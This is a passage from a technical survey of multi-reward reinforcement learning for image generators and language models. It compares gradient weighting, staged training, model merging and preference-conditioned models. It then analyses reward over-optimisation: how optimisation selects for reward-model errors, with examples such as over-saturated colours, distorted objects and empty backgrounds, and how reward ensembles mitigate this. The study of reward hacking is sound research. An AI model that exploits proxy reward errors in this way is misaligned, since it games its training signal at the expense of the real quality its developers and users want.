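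|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Equal weights on raw rewards | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

APEX loses some text-rendering accuracy and improves on everything else, as one would expect once the OCR reward's larger spread no longer lets it dominate.

APEX gives a reward less weight when it conflicts with most of the others, whereas MARBLE gives it more. Suppose four rewards have identical gradients and a fifth has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with each of them. MGDA on unit-length gradients gives the fifth reward half the total weight. APEX halves the fifth reward's priority and lowers the others' by only an eighth. The two methods can't both be right about how to treat the conflicting reward, but both beat a sum of raw rewards, most likely because both normalise separately for each reward.

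The form of APEX's weights also supports this, because the softmax keeps them fairly even. If one of four gradients makes up 70% of the total length and the others 10% each, with no conflict and a headroom factor of 1.2 for all, the largest weight is 41% and the others are 20% each. Removing the separate normalisation made PickScore, DeQA and aesthetics stagnate. Removing any one of the three factors lowered the hypervolume by 10% to 15%. Hypervolume multiplies the gains on four rewards, so losing only 4% of each gain is enough to lower it by 15%. Each result comes from a single run.

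### The case for a plain sum

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, have already debated whether combining gradients works better than adding losses. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding the losses matched or beat complex gradient methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning, provided that training also used standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques. They suggest that many of the gradient methods work partly as regularisers. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and found no gain over what ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses could achieve.

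Both findings are about carefully set-up sums. The image experiments don't test them, because the baseline for both MARBLE and APEX is mainly an equally weighted sum of raw rewards on very different scales. MARBLE's run with equal coefficients comes closest to a well-prepared plain sum, and it closes most of the gap on the preference scores but not on GenEval or OCR.

Reward gradients may conflict less when language models are trained with reinforcement learning, which would leave these methods less to correct. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that gradients from different tasks are nearly at right angles in GRPO, partly because the advantages in each group add up to zero, which cancels whatever the outputs' gradients have in common. *ORPG* (2026) tracked two or more reward gradients through 100 training steps in four versions of its method. Two versions recorded no conflicts, and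 PCGrad has no effect when gradients don't conflict.

Results from training are mixed. In Lu and Jiang's comparison of nine methods, MGDA did worst on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, where its accuracy on mathematics fell 0.42 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for the plain weighted sum. On the instruction-following test, only the weighted sum, Dynamic and COVER kept all three rewards above 0.69. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, however, only the weighted sum showed interference. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested an improved version of MGDA in preference training without reinforcement learning. With the larger of their two models, it beat equal weights on all four objectives, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points in net win rate.

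Lu and colleagues report that their Dynamic method, which sets reward weights from gradients, consistently beat fixed weights. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, retested it against a much cheaper rule. SAW weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a pass/fail reward that half the outputs earn gets about seven times the weight of one that 98% earn. This table gives accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark, in per cent:

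| Model | Method | Equal weights | Weights from gradients | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
| | GDPO | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
| | GDPO | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |

Weights from gradients beat equal weights in three of the four comparisons, each time by less than a percentage point, and SAW did slightly better in all four. The gradient method made each training step 159% to 189% longer, while SAW added less than 3%.

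## Training on the rewards separately

The methods described so far, including MARBLE, are designed to improve every reward with each update. Developers can instead train on different rewards at different times, or train a separate model on each reward and merge the models. They can also train one model for many trade-offs between the rewards and let the user choose among them.

### Training in stages

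Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards, but never on all five at once:

| Stage | Prompts | Rewards, equally weighted | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General | PickScore, CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 | 800 |
| 2 | GenEval | The same three and GenEval | 300 |
| 3 | General | PickScore, CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 | 200 |
| 4 | GenEval | The same three and GenEval | 200 |
| 5 | OCR | The same three and OCR | 100 |

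Training began with the three general rewards because the model makes poor pictures without guidance. OCR needed little training time, since in a run on OCR alone the score came close to its maximum within 100 iterations.

Zhao and colleagues compared this model with one trained on a weighted sum of all five rewards at once. The two scored almost the same on GenEval (0.94 for staged training, 0.92 for the weighted sum) and OCR (0.91 for both). Staged training did much better on PickScore (23.80 against 21.53), CLIPScore (0.293 against 0.267) and HPS (0.331 against 0.300). These results don't support Zhao and colleagues' claim that the weighted sum did substantially worse on the specialist rewards, GenEval and OCR. Twenty people also rated the quality of 30 pictures from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.58 for staged training, 2.79 for the weighted sum and 4.41 for MARBLE.

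The differences in scale described earlier may explain much of this, since the staged run spent 1,000 of its 1,600 iterations on stages that used neither GenEval nor OCR.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the order, the prompts and the length of each stage by hand. A model can also forget one reward while it trains on another, so adding a reward often means going back to earlier ones, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Stages 3 and 4 both return to earlier rewards. Zheng and colleagues report only the final scores, so it is unclear how much the model forgot along the way or whether both returns were necessary.

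### Averaging the weights of several models

*Rewarded Soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trains one copy of the model on each reward and then averages the copies' weights. The developer can choose each copy's share of the average after training.

It is not obvious that averaging the weights of two networks should give a working network. Suppose all the copies start from weights $\theta_0$, and training on reward $i$ moves copy $i$ by $d_i$. If the moves are small enough for each reward to change roughly in a straight line, then for proportions $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1,

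$$r_m\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i d_i\Big) \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, r_m(\theta_0 + d_i).$$

If a reward changes linearly between the weights of copies trained on different rewards, averaging the weights gives a model that scores the average of the copies' scores. If the reward curves like the top of a hill instead, the merged model scores higher than that average.

Averaging the weights of copies trained on different rewards fails when the weights between them perform poorly. Take a model with two weights whose output is their product. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give an output of 1, but their average, $(0, 0)$, gives 0. Large networks have many equivalent settings like these. Copies that start from the same point and stay near it tend to avoid the problem, but copies that start from different points or move far away may not.

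Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, trained three copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one each on GenEval, PickScore and OCR, and then merged them. The merged model scored close to the straight-line prediction, which is the average of the three copies' scores. On GenEval the copies scored 0.93, 0.76 and 0.68, an average of 0.79, and the merged model also scored 0.79. On PickScore the average was 22.34 and the merged model scored 22.28. On OCR the merged model scored 0.805, slightly above the average of 0.77.

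On each reward, the merged model usually scores well below the specialist trained on that reward, because it averages that specialist with two models that never trained on it.

### Merging repeatedly

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to merge several times. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Each round works as follows:

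1. Starting from the current model, train one adapter on each reward, in parallel, with GRPO.
2. Average the adapters and add the result to the model's weights.
3. Reset the adapters, and make the merged model the new reference for the KL penalty.

*MapReduce LoRA* used four rounds of training for images. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its supplement lists 10,200 training steps across the three rewards in the first round, and about 10,000 in the other three rounds combined. All the experiments ran on 32 A100 GPUs.

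Chen and colleagues compared this with two kinds of joint training of similar length. In one, each picture received only the reward that matched its prompt. In the other, pictures made from GenEval and OCR prompts received the average of their matching reward and PickScore.

| Training | SD 3.5: GenEval | PickScore | OCR | FLUX.1-dev: GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 | 0.67 | 22.01 | 0.573 |
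| Specialist for that reward | 0.93 | 23.36 | 0.934 | 0.90 | 23.57 | 0.971 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 | 0.77 | 22.50 | 0.868 |
| Joint, one reward per picture | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.942 | 0.88 | 22.03 | 0.932 |
| Joint, PickScore averaged in | 0.67 | 21.83 | 0.641 | 0.88 | 22.11 | 0.952 |
| MapReduce LoRA | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.923 | 0.89 | 22.95 | 0.957 |

MapReduce LoRA and the better joint runs both come close to the specialists on GenEval and OCR. MapReduce LoRA's main advantage is on PickScore, where it keeps 49% of the specialist's gain on Stable Diffusion and 61% on FLUX, compared with 18% and 7% for the best joint runs.

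The joint runs may be a weak baseline, though. Including PickScore in the averaged reward left Stable Diffusion almost untrained but worked on FLUX, so the Stable Diffusion result looks more like a failed run than a fault of joint training. PromptRL's joint training on FLUX.1-dev nearly matched the PickScore it reached with single-reward training.

The Rewarded Soups row reports results from the first merge, after about half the training. A fairer test kept the total number of steps fixed. In that test, merging ten times beat merging once at the end of training by 11.8% on GenEval, 10.7% on OCR and 1.6% on PickScore. Merging four times did nearly as well as merging ten times.

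PickScore stalls at about half the specialist's gain because the other two specialists keep undoing it. These are the PickScores of all three specialists on Stable Diffusion, before and after merging:

| Round | PickScore specialist | GenEval specialist | OCR specialist | Average | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.36 | 21.85 | 21.80 | 22.34 | 22.28 |
| 2 | 23.21 | 22.10 | 21.99 | 22.43 | 22.44 |
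| 3 | 23.24 | 22.14 | 22.13 | 22.50 | 22.55 |

The GenEval and OCR specialists began round 2 from a merged model with a PickScore of 22.28 and ended it at 22.10 and 21.99. On average, they lost nearly half of the merged model's gain over the untrained model, and the same happened in round 3. If two of the three specialists forget half of the merged model's gain each round and the third restores the full gain, the average of the three settles at half the full gain. After round 4 the score was still 22.55. Shorter rounds leave less time to forget, which may be why ten merges gave a slightly higher PickScore than four.

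Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that repeated merging converges to a point where the gradient of the average reward is zero. The claim is only approximately true, because merging balances how far the specialists move, not how steep the rewards are at the merged model. For example, a model with one weight, $x$, might have the rewards $-\tfrac32(x-1)^2$ and $-\tfrac12(x+1)^2$. Their average is highest at $x = 0.5$, but with the largest step size that the proof allows, repeated merging settles at $x = 0.33$. Longer rounds would move it towards 0, halfway between the points where the two rewards are highest.

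Merging works best when training on one reward also improves the others. On the video generator HunyuanVideo, training on visual quality alone also raised motion quality, from 0.95 to 1.20. After three rounds, the merged model scored 4.81 on visual quality and 1.81 on motion, above the original specialists' 4.37 and 1.66, although it had also trained for longer. With five rewards on Stable Diffusion, all five improved, but reaching similar levels took 1.66 times as many steps.

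### One model that takes the weights as an input

Merging lets a developer change the proportions later, but only by mixing stored adapters. ParetoSlider, by Golan and colleagues, trains a single model that takes the reward weights as an input, alongside the prompt. One training step works like this:

1. For each prompt, draw a set of weights at random, such as 0.7 for photorealism and 0.3 for sketch style. Some draws put all the weight on one reward, because a continuous random draw would never land exactly there.
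2. Generate a group of pictures with the prompt and those weights as inputs.
3. Normalise each reward separately within the group.
4. Compute a DiffusionNFT loss for each reward, multiply each loss by its weight, add them up and update the model.

Taking the weights as an input lets the model learn a different behaviour for each random draw, instead of one compromise between all of them. The added layers make up less than 0.5% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

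Golan and colleagues stress that they combine the losses and not the advantages. As with MARBLE, this makes no difference unless training clips an advantage, which can't happen here because they clip at 5 and no advantage in a group of 24 pictures can exceed $\sqrt{23} \approx 4.8$. When they instead added the raw rewards together first, the model collapsed towards photorealism, most likely because the rewards were no longer normalised separately.

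To test how well one model covers the Pareto front, they swept the weights from pure photorealism to pure sketch in 21 steps and scored pictures for 100 prompts with held-out metrics. Each cell gives the photorealism score followed by the sketch score.

| Weight on sketch | ParetoSlider | Rewarded Soups | Separate model for each weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.13 |
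| 0.25 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.10 / 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.11 / 0.19 | – |
| 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.19 |

Comparing methods at the same weight can mislead, because the same weight may put them at different points on the same front, so it is better to compare them at the same sketch score. At a sketch score of 0.19, ParetoSlider reaches a photorealism of 0.30 and Rewarded Soups 0.13, so ParetoSlider's front is further out. Its hypervolume was also more than twice as large (0.024 against 0.010).

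The slider's effect is uneven. Photorealism barely changes until the weight on sketch reaches 0.4, then drops from 0.50 to 0.30 as the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6. ParetoSlider's advantage in coverage disappears in image editing, where its hypervolume was 0.169, compared with 0.167 for separate models, with standard errors of over 0.02. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoSlider has the same limitation as weighted sums, so it can't be relied on to find a compromise like editing model C. They tried smooth Tchebycheff weighting, which is not a plain weighted sum, but the model jumped between the two extremes.

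ParetoSlider takes much less compute than training a separate model for each set of weights. A fixed-weight run took 17.3 minutes per epoch on six A100 GPUs, and ParetoSlider added 0.7 minutes per epoch for two rewards. At 12 epochs per run, it covers the whole range of weights in 3.6 hours, compared with 17.3 hours for five separate models.

### Selecting pictures instead of weighting rewards

To find good trade-offs, Parrot (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores every picture in a batch on all the rewards and trains only on those that no other picture in the batch dominates. A picture with model C's scores would therefore be kept, even though no weighted sum of the rewards would rank it first.

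The filter weakens as developers add rewards. If the rewards are unrelated, about 4 pictures in a batch of 24 are non-dominated with two rewards, and about 16 with five. Barring ties, the picture with the highest score on any one reward also always survives, even if it scores very poorly on all the others.

Parrot also adds a token for each reward to the prompt, so that the model can learn which images each reward scores highly. Chen and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and train each token to imitate one specialist. Adding these tokens to their merged Stable Diffusion model raised PickScore from 22.55 to 22.78 and GenEval from 0.90 to 0.92. The main gains they report for that model include the effect of the tokens. On FLUX, the tokens gave much less stable control.

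### Comparing the routes

| Route | Training | Models to keep | Control after training | Exposure to over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | One run with a hand-made schedule | One | None | Later stages can exploit their rewards with earlier ones switched off |
| Rewarded Soups | One run per reward | One per reward | Any mixture | No second reward restrains a specialist, but averaging dilutes its faults |
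| MapReduce LoRA | One run per reward in every round | One, plus adapters for control | Mixtures of the last round's adapters | As above, and the KL reference moves with every merge |
| ParetoSlider | One slightly slower run | One | Any weights | A user can choose a single reward and get its exploits |
| Parrot | One run | One | Little | Pictures that exploit one reward survive the selection |

A specialist may already be over-optimised before merging. Chen and colleagues' PickScore specialist on FLUX raised its PickScore from 22.01 to 23.57, but its score on VILA, a held-out measure of beauty, fell from 6.63 to 5.51. That run had no KL penalty. The Stable Diffusion specialist had a small one, and its VILA score rose, though the two base models also differ in other ways. The supplement also describes PickScore specialists that drift into one narrow style and OCR specialists that draw ever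 larger text. Merging brought FLUX's VILA score back up to 6.57. Averaging can dilute a fault that only one specialist has, but the merged model is likely to keep a fault that all of them learn.

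## How a reward is over-optimised, and whether several rewards prevent it

Over-optimisation can happen even when the training algorithm works correctly. Every reward is real quality plus an error, so an algorithm that searches for high scores finds both good outputs and outputs whose scores are too high. Good outputs are easier to find early in training, but once most outputs are good, the highest scores increasingly go to the overrated ones.

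### Selecting for error

Suppose an image generator makes three kinds of picture for one prompt:

| Kind | Share | Real quality | Error | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Good | 10% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 2 | +8 | 10 |

The simplest way to optimise a reward is *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ pictures and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means harder optimisation. On average, the chosen picture has these values:

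| $n$ | Proxy score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Quality peaks at 7.7 when $n$ is about 38, then falls far below its starting value. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it cannot be used to decide when to stop.

Reinforcement learning makes the same selection gradually. The overrated pictures score 2 points higher than the good ones, so with a step size of 0.5, each exponential update of the kind behind the covariance law multiplies the ratio of overrated to good pictures by 2.7. The overrated pictures start out 100 times rarer but outnumber the good ones after five updates.

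How much harm the errors do depends on their distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a mild case, in which the quality $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. The expected quality of an output with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

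If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. It can fall only if the errors in the score are worse than independent normal noise, as with the rare, badly overrated pictures in the example.

### The curve for language models

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised against each proxy, and tracked the gold score as the language model moved away from its starting point.

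They measured the distance moved as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

with different constants for each method. Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the errors take over. With best-of-n, invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ give a peak gain of 1 at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. At $d=3$, or about 22,000 responses, the gain is down to 0.75. Halving $\beta$ would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

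They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and checked that it predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance, so the size of the model being trained mattered less than one might expect.

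Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that no longer resemble the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Collecting new labels on the current model's outputs should therefore help. Under their simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a freshly trained proxy, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score.

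The gold score is still a model's output, and the gold model and its proxies have similar architectures. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall.

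The second extension concerns the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed quality, the gain in real quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. On this account, the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A looser limit gives the policy more room to exploit errors without making larger real gains possible.

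In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the best gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The exact form is again uncertain, because plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they have not tested the law on a policy that changes in training.

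### Four ways to train Janus-Pro

For image generators, much of the evidence comes from held-out metrics and looking at the pictures. Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with four reward settings: HPS alone, the object detector Grounding DINO, a learned judge of prompt match called ORM, and HPS plus the detector. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, but they plot only the first 1,200 for HPS alone because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards.

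| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | The pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetics | Detector, ORM | Vivid, over-saturated colours; objects less accurate and badly placed |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, aesthetics, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects; less variety and realism |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetics, DeQA | Much like the detector's |
| HPS and detector | Both, steadily but moderately | No clear drop reported | Still over-saturated and unrealistic |

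PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of prompt match) showed no consistent upward trend in any run.

Some faults appeared under every reward. The pictures contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector did not remove these distortions.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible defects for the same prompt. They measured how often each scorer gave the clean picture the higher score, counting a tie as half right.

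| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Defective picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

HPS rated the clean picture higher 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing with this many pairs. The detector and ORM each gave both pictures the same score on more than 70% of the pairs, but when the scores differed, they were right about three quarters of the time. A detector that finds the requested racket gives the full score even if the racket is bent. The aesthetics and MANIQA scores both favoured the defective picture more often than chance would explain.

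### A reward for visible defects

Hong and colleagues then built *ArtifactReward*, a reward for the missing property. They ask a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

They optimised only the wording of the question and did not train the model itself. An automatic procedure started with a one-line question, collected pictures that the model got wrong, asked for an explanation of the errors, rewrote the question and kept the versions that worked best. This took only about 200 labelled pictures. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

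ArtifactReward picked the clean picture with an accuracy of 0.80. Hong and colleagues do not describe keeping the test pairs separate from the pictures used to tune the question, so this figure may be too high. The results of training with it are better evidence. They added it to each reward setting and tested the models on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates prompt match, realism and beauty. These are the realism scores for both sizes of Janus-Pro:

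| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, including a combination of four rewards, where it rose from 0.495 to 0.558 on the smaller model. It usually lowered beauty somewhat. With HPS and the detector on the smaller model, the beauty score fell from 0.596 to 0.521, probably because the colours became less exaggerated.

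All four runs of the smaller model without ArtifactReward scored higher on realism than the untrained model, even though Hong and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as distorted and unrealistic. The untrained model's pictures may have been so poor that training improved them overall while adding new faults. GPT-4o may also fail to detect bent rackets, as the other scorers do. The larger model started from a much better score, and training it on HPS or the detector alone lowered realism, while training it on ORM or the combined reward raised it.

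EvalAlign, a benchmark more focused on whether objects look physically right, supports the account of the distortions. The untrained smaller model scored 0.764, and the four runs scored between 0.756 and 0.784, so training brought little or no improvement. With ArtifactReward, they scored between 0.876 and 0.930. (The 7B results on this benchmark are less reliable, since the detector and the combined reward have identical scores to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.)

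All these benchmarks use AI judges. ArtifactReward is one too, so some of its advantage could come from faults that all the judges miss.

### Empty backgrounds and the KL penalty

Liang and colleagues found a different fault when they trained on GenEval alone. The images contained the requested objects, but the backgrounds became plain or disappeared, sometimes very early in training. GenEval gives no credit for a background, and clutter can only confuse the object detector, so an empty scene is the safest way to pass. *GARDO* (2025) reports a similar problem for text, where training on OCR alone with Flow-GRPO raised the OCR score but lowered image quality.

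Adding HPS kept the objects and gave fuller, more natural scenes. Liang and colleagues report that this delays and lessens over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it, so they advise stopping training early.

They also tested a KL penalty. It slowed the rise in reward, but when runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their pictures had similar faults. Gao and colleagues measured a similar effect in language models. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, not on the size of the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

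This helps explain why researchers disagree about the penalty. After a fixed number of steps, a run with a penalty usually looks better because the model has changed less. Comparing runs at the same reward removes that advantage.

Liang and colleagues' evidence on these points is largely visual. They show sample pictures from the GenEval runs and describe what they observed with the KL penalty, but they don't count empty backgrounds or ask people to rate the pictures. They also don't report the step at which the faults return after HPS is added, so the length of the delay is unknown.

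### When a second reward helps

Suppose we add a second proxy to the example with three kinds of picture and train on the average of the two. Each proxy overrates 0.1% of pictures, giving them a score of 10 when their quality is 2.

If the two proxies' errors are independent, a picture that one proxy wrongly scores 10 usually gets a 2 from the other. Its average is 6, which is lower than a good picture's 8. Only one picture in a million wrongly gets a 10 from both. If the errors are shared, both proxies overrate the same pictures, and averaging gives the same scores as using one proxy alone.

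A weak second proxy is worse. Suppose it gives a score of 20 to 1% of pictures that don't deserve it, and these are different from the ones the first proxy overrates. Even if the first proxy correctly gives these pictures a 2, their average score is 11, which is higher than that of any other picture.

| $n$ | One proxy | Two, independent errors | Two, shared errors | One good, one weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
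| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

*Real quality of the chosen picture.*

When the errors are independent, quality still falls eventually, but it reaches 4.2 only when $n$ is about a million. This matches the delay that Liang and colleagues describe. Adding the weak proxy makes quality fall sooner than it does with one proxy, so an extra reward can do harm.

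Several rewards therefore protect quality provided that their errors differ and none of them is so easy to exploit that its inflated score outweighs low scores from the others. *Strong Reward Only*, an early version of a paper on image generators, likewise concludes that using several rewards doesn't in itself prevent over-optimisation and that the outcome depends on how reliable they are.

The image experiments fit the first condition. GenEval does not score the background but HPS does, so adding HPS can correct errors there. However, HPS rates a bent racket no lower than an undistorted one, and GenEval's detector usually gives both the same score. Combining the two rewards therefore adds almost no information about structural defects, and the defects remain. ArtifactReward helps because it responds to defects that the other two do not measure.

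The way the scores are combined can help with the second condition. Taking the lower of the two scores instead of their average would reject the pictures that the weak proxy overrates, because the first proxy still gives them a 2. Capping a reward at the point where it stops tracking quality, as Moskovitz and colleagues do, also limits how much a single error can contribute, but neither method helps if both proxies make the same errors.

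### Reward ensembles

Researchers tested this idea on language models before applying it to images. A *reward ensemble* is a set of reward models that are all meant to predict the same human preferences. The models differ only in how they were trained, so any protection the ensemble gives must come from differences in their errors.

For normally distributed errors, the benefit is easy to calculate. If each of $K$ reward models has an error variance of $\sigma_Z^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in their average has a variance of

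$$\sigma_Z^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

Averaging removes the second term as $K$ grows but leaves the first untouched. If quality and each model's error have equal variances, this is how much of any gain in the average score is real:

| Reward models | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 5 | 83% | 63% |
| 100 | 99% | 66% |

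A hundred reward models with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors do slightly worse than two independent ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise argues that when judges are correlated, adding more of them adds less information than their number suggests. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a large ensemble leads to the policy that is best for its members' average reward. That is the right policy if the members have no shared bias, but any bias they share carries over to the policy.

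Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that optimising against one reward model often failed to raise the score of another trained on the same data, so the models had different errors to exploit. Ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation and outperformed single models. They worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Some exploits still worked, because all the members made similar errors.

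Pretraining several large reward models takes a lot of compute. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead used one shared network with three output layers and took the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Unlike a critic's value heads, these layers score finished responses. With ordinary PPO, the gold score rose and then fell, as in the earlier experiments. The three-headed model avoided much of the fall and did about as well as three separate reward models, while using less memory and time.

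The separate models that Ahmed and colleagues used for comparison appear to have started from the same fine-tuned language model, so they probably shared many errors, as would heads on one network, which share almost everything. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding that separate pretraining matters. It shows that an ensemble of heads can match an ensemble that takes more compute but has limited variety, though it doesn't show how either would compare with reward models pretrained separately.

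Image rewards such as HPS, OCR and GenEval differ more than the members of an ensemble do, because they measure different things by different methods. They are therefore less likely to share a particular error, but fewer of them measure any given fault. If only the HPS score falls when the background is empty, HPS must have enough weight for that fall to outweigh the rise in the GenEval score.

### Prompts with different attainable scores

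Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trace over-optimisation to a different cause, which is that some prompts allow higher scores than others. Suppose a good picture of a sunset can reach a preference score of 0.34, while a good picture of a grey pebble can reach only 0.26. If training aims for 0.34 on both prompts, it will keep pushing the pebble's score past 0.26, which the model can achieve only by exploiting the reward, perhaps with garish colours.

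They write the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x),$$

where $C$ is a constant that stands for the highest total reward across all prompts. Their proof says that if $C$ is higher than an acceptable picture can score on some prompt, minimising this loss leads to over-optimisation on that prompt.

The first assumption, that attainable scores differ, is plausible. Ba and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts, and the ranges of scores differed clearly. (The best of 50 pictures gives only a lower limit on what an acceptable picture could score.)

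The second assumption, that the common target causes the problem, fails for this loss. The gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k w_k \nabla R_k(x),$$

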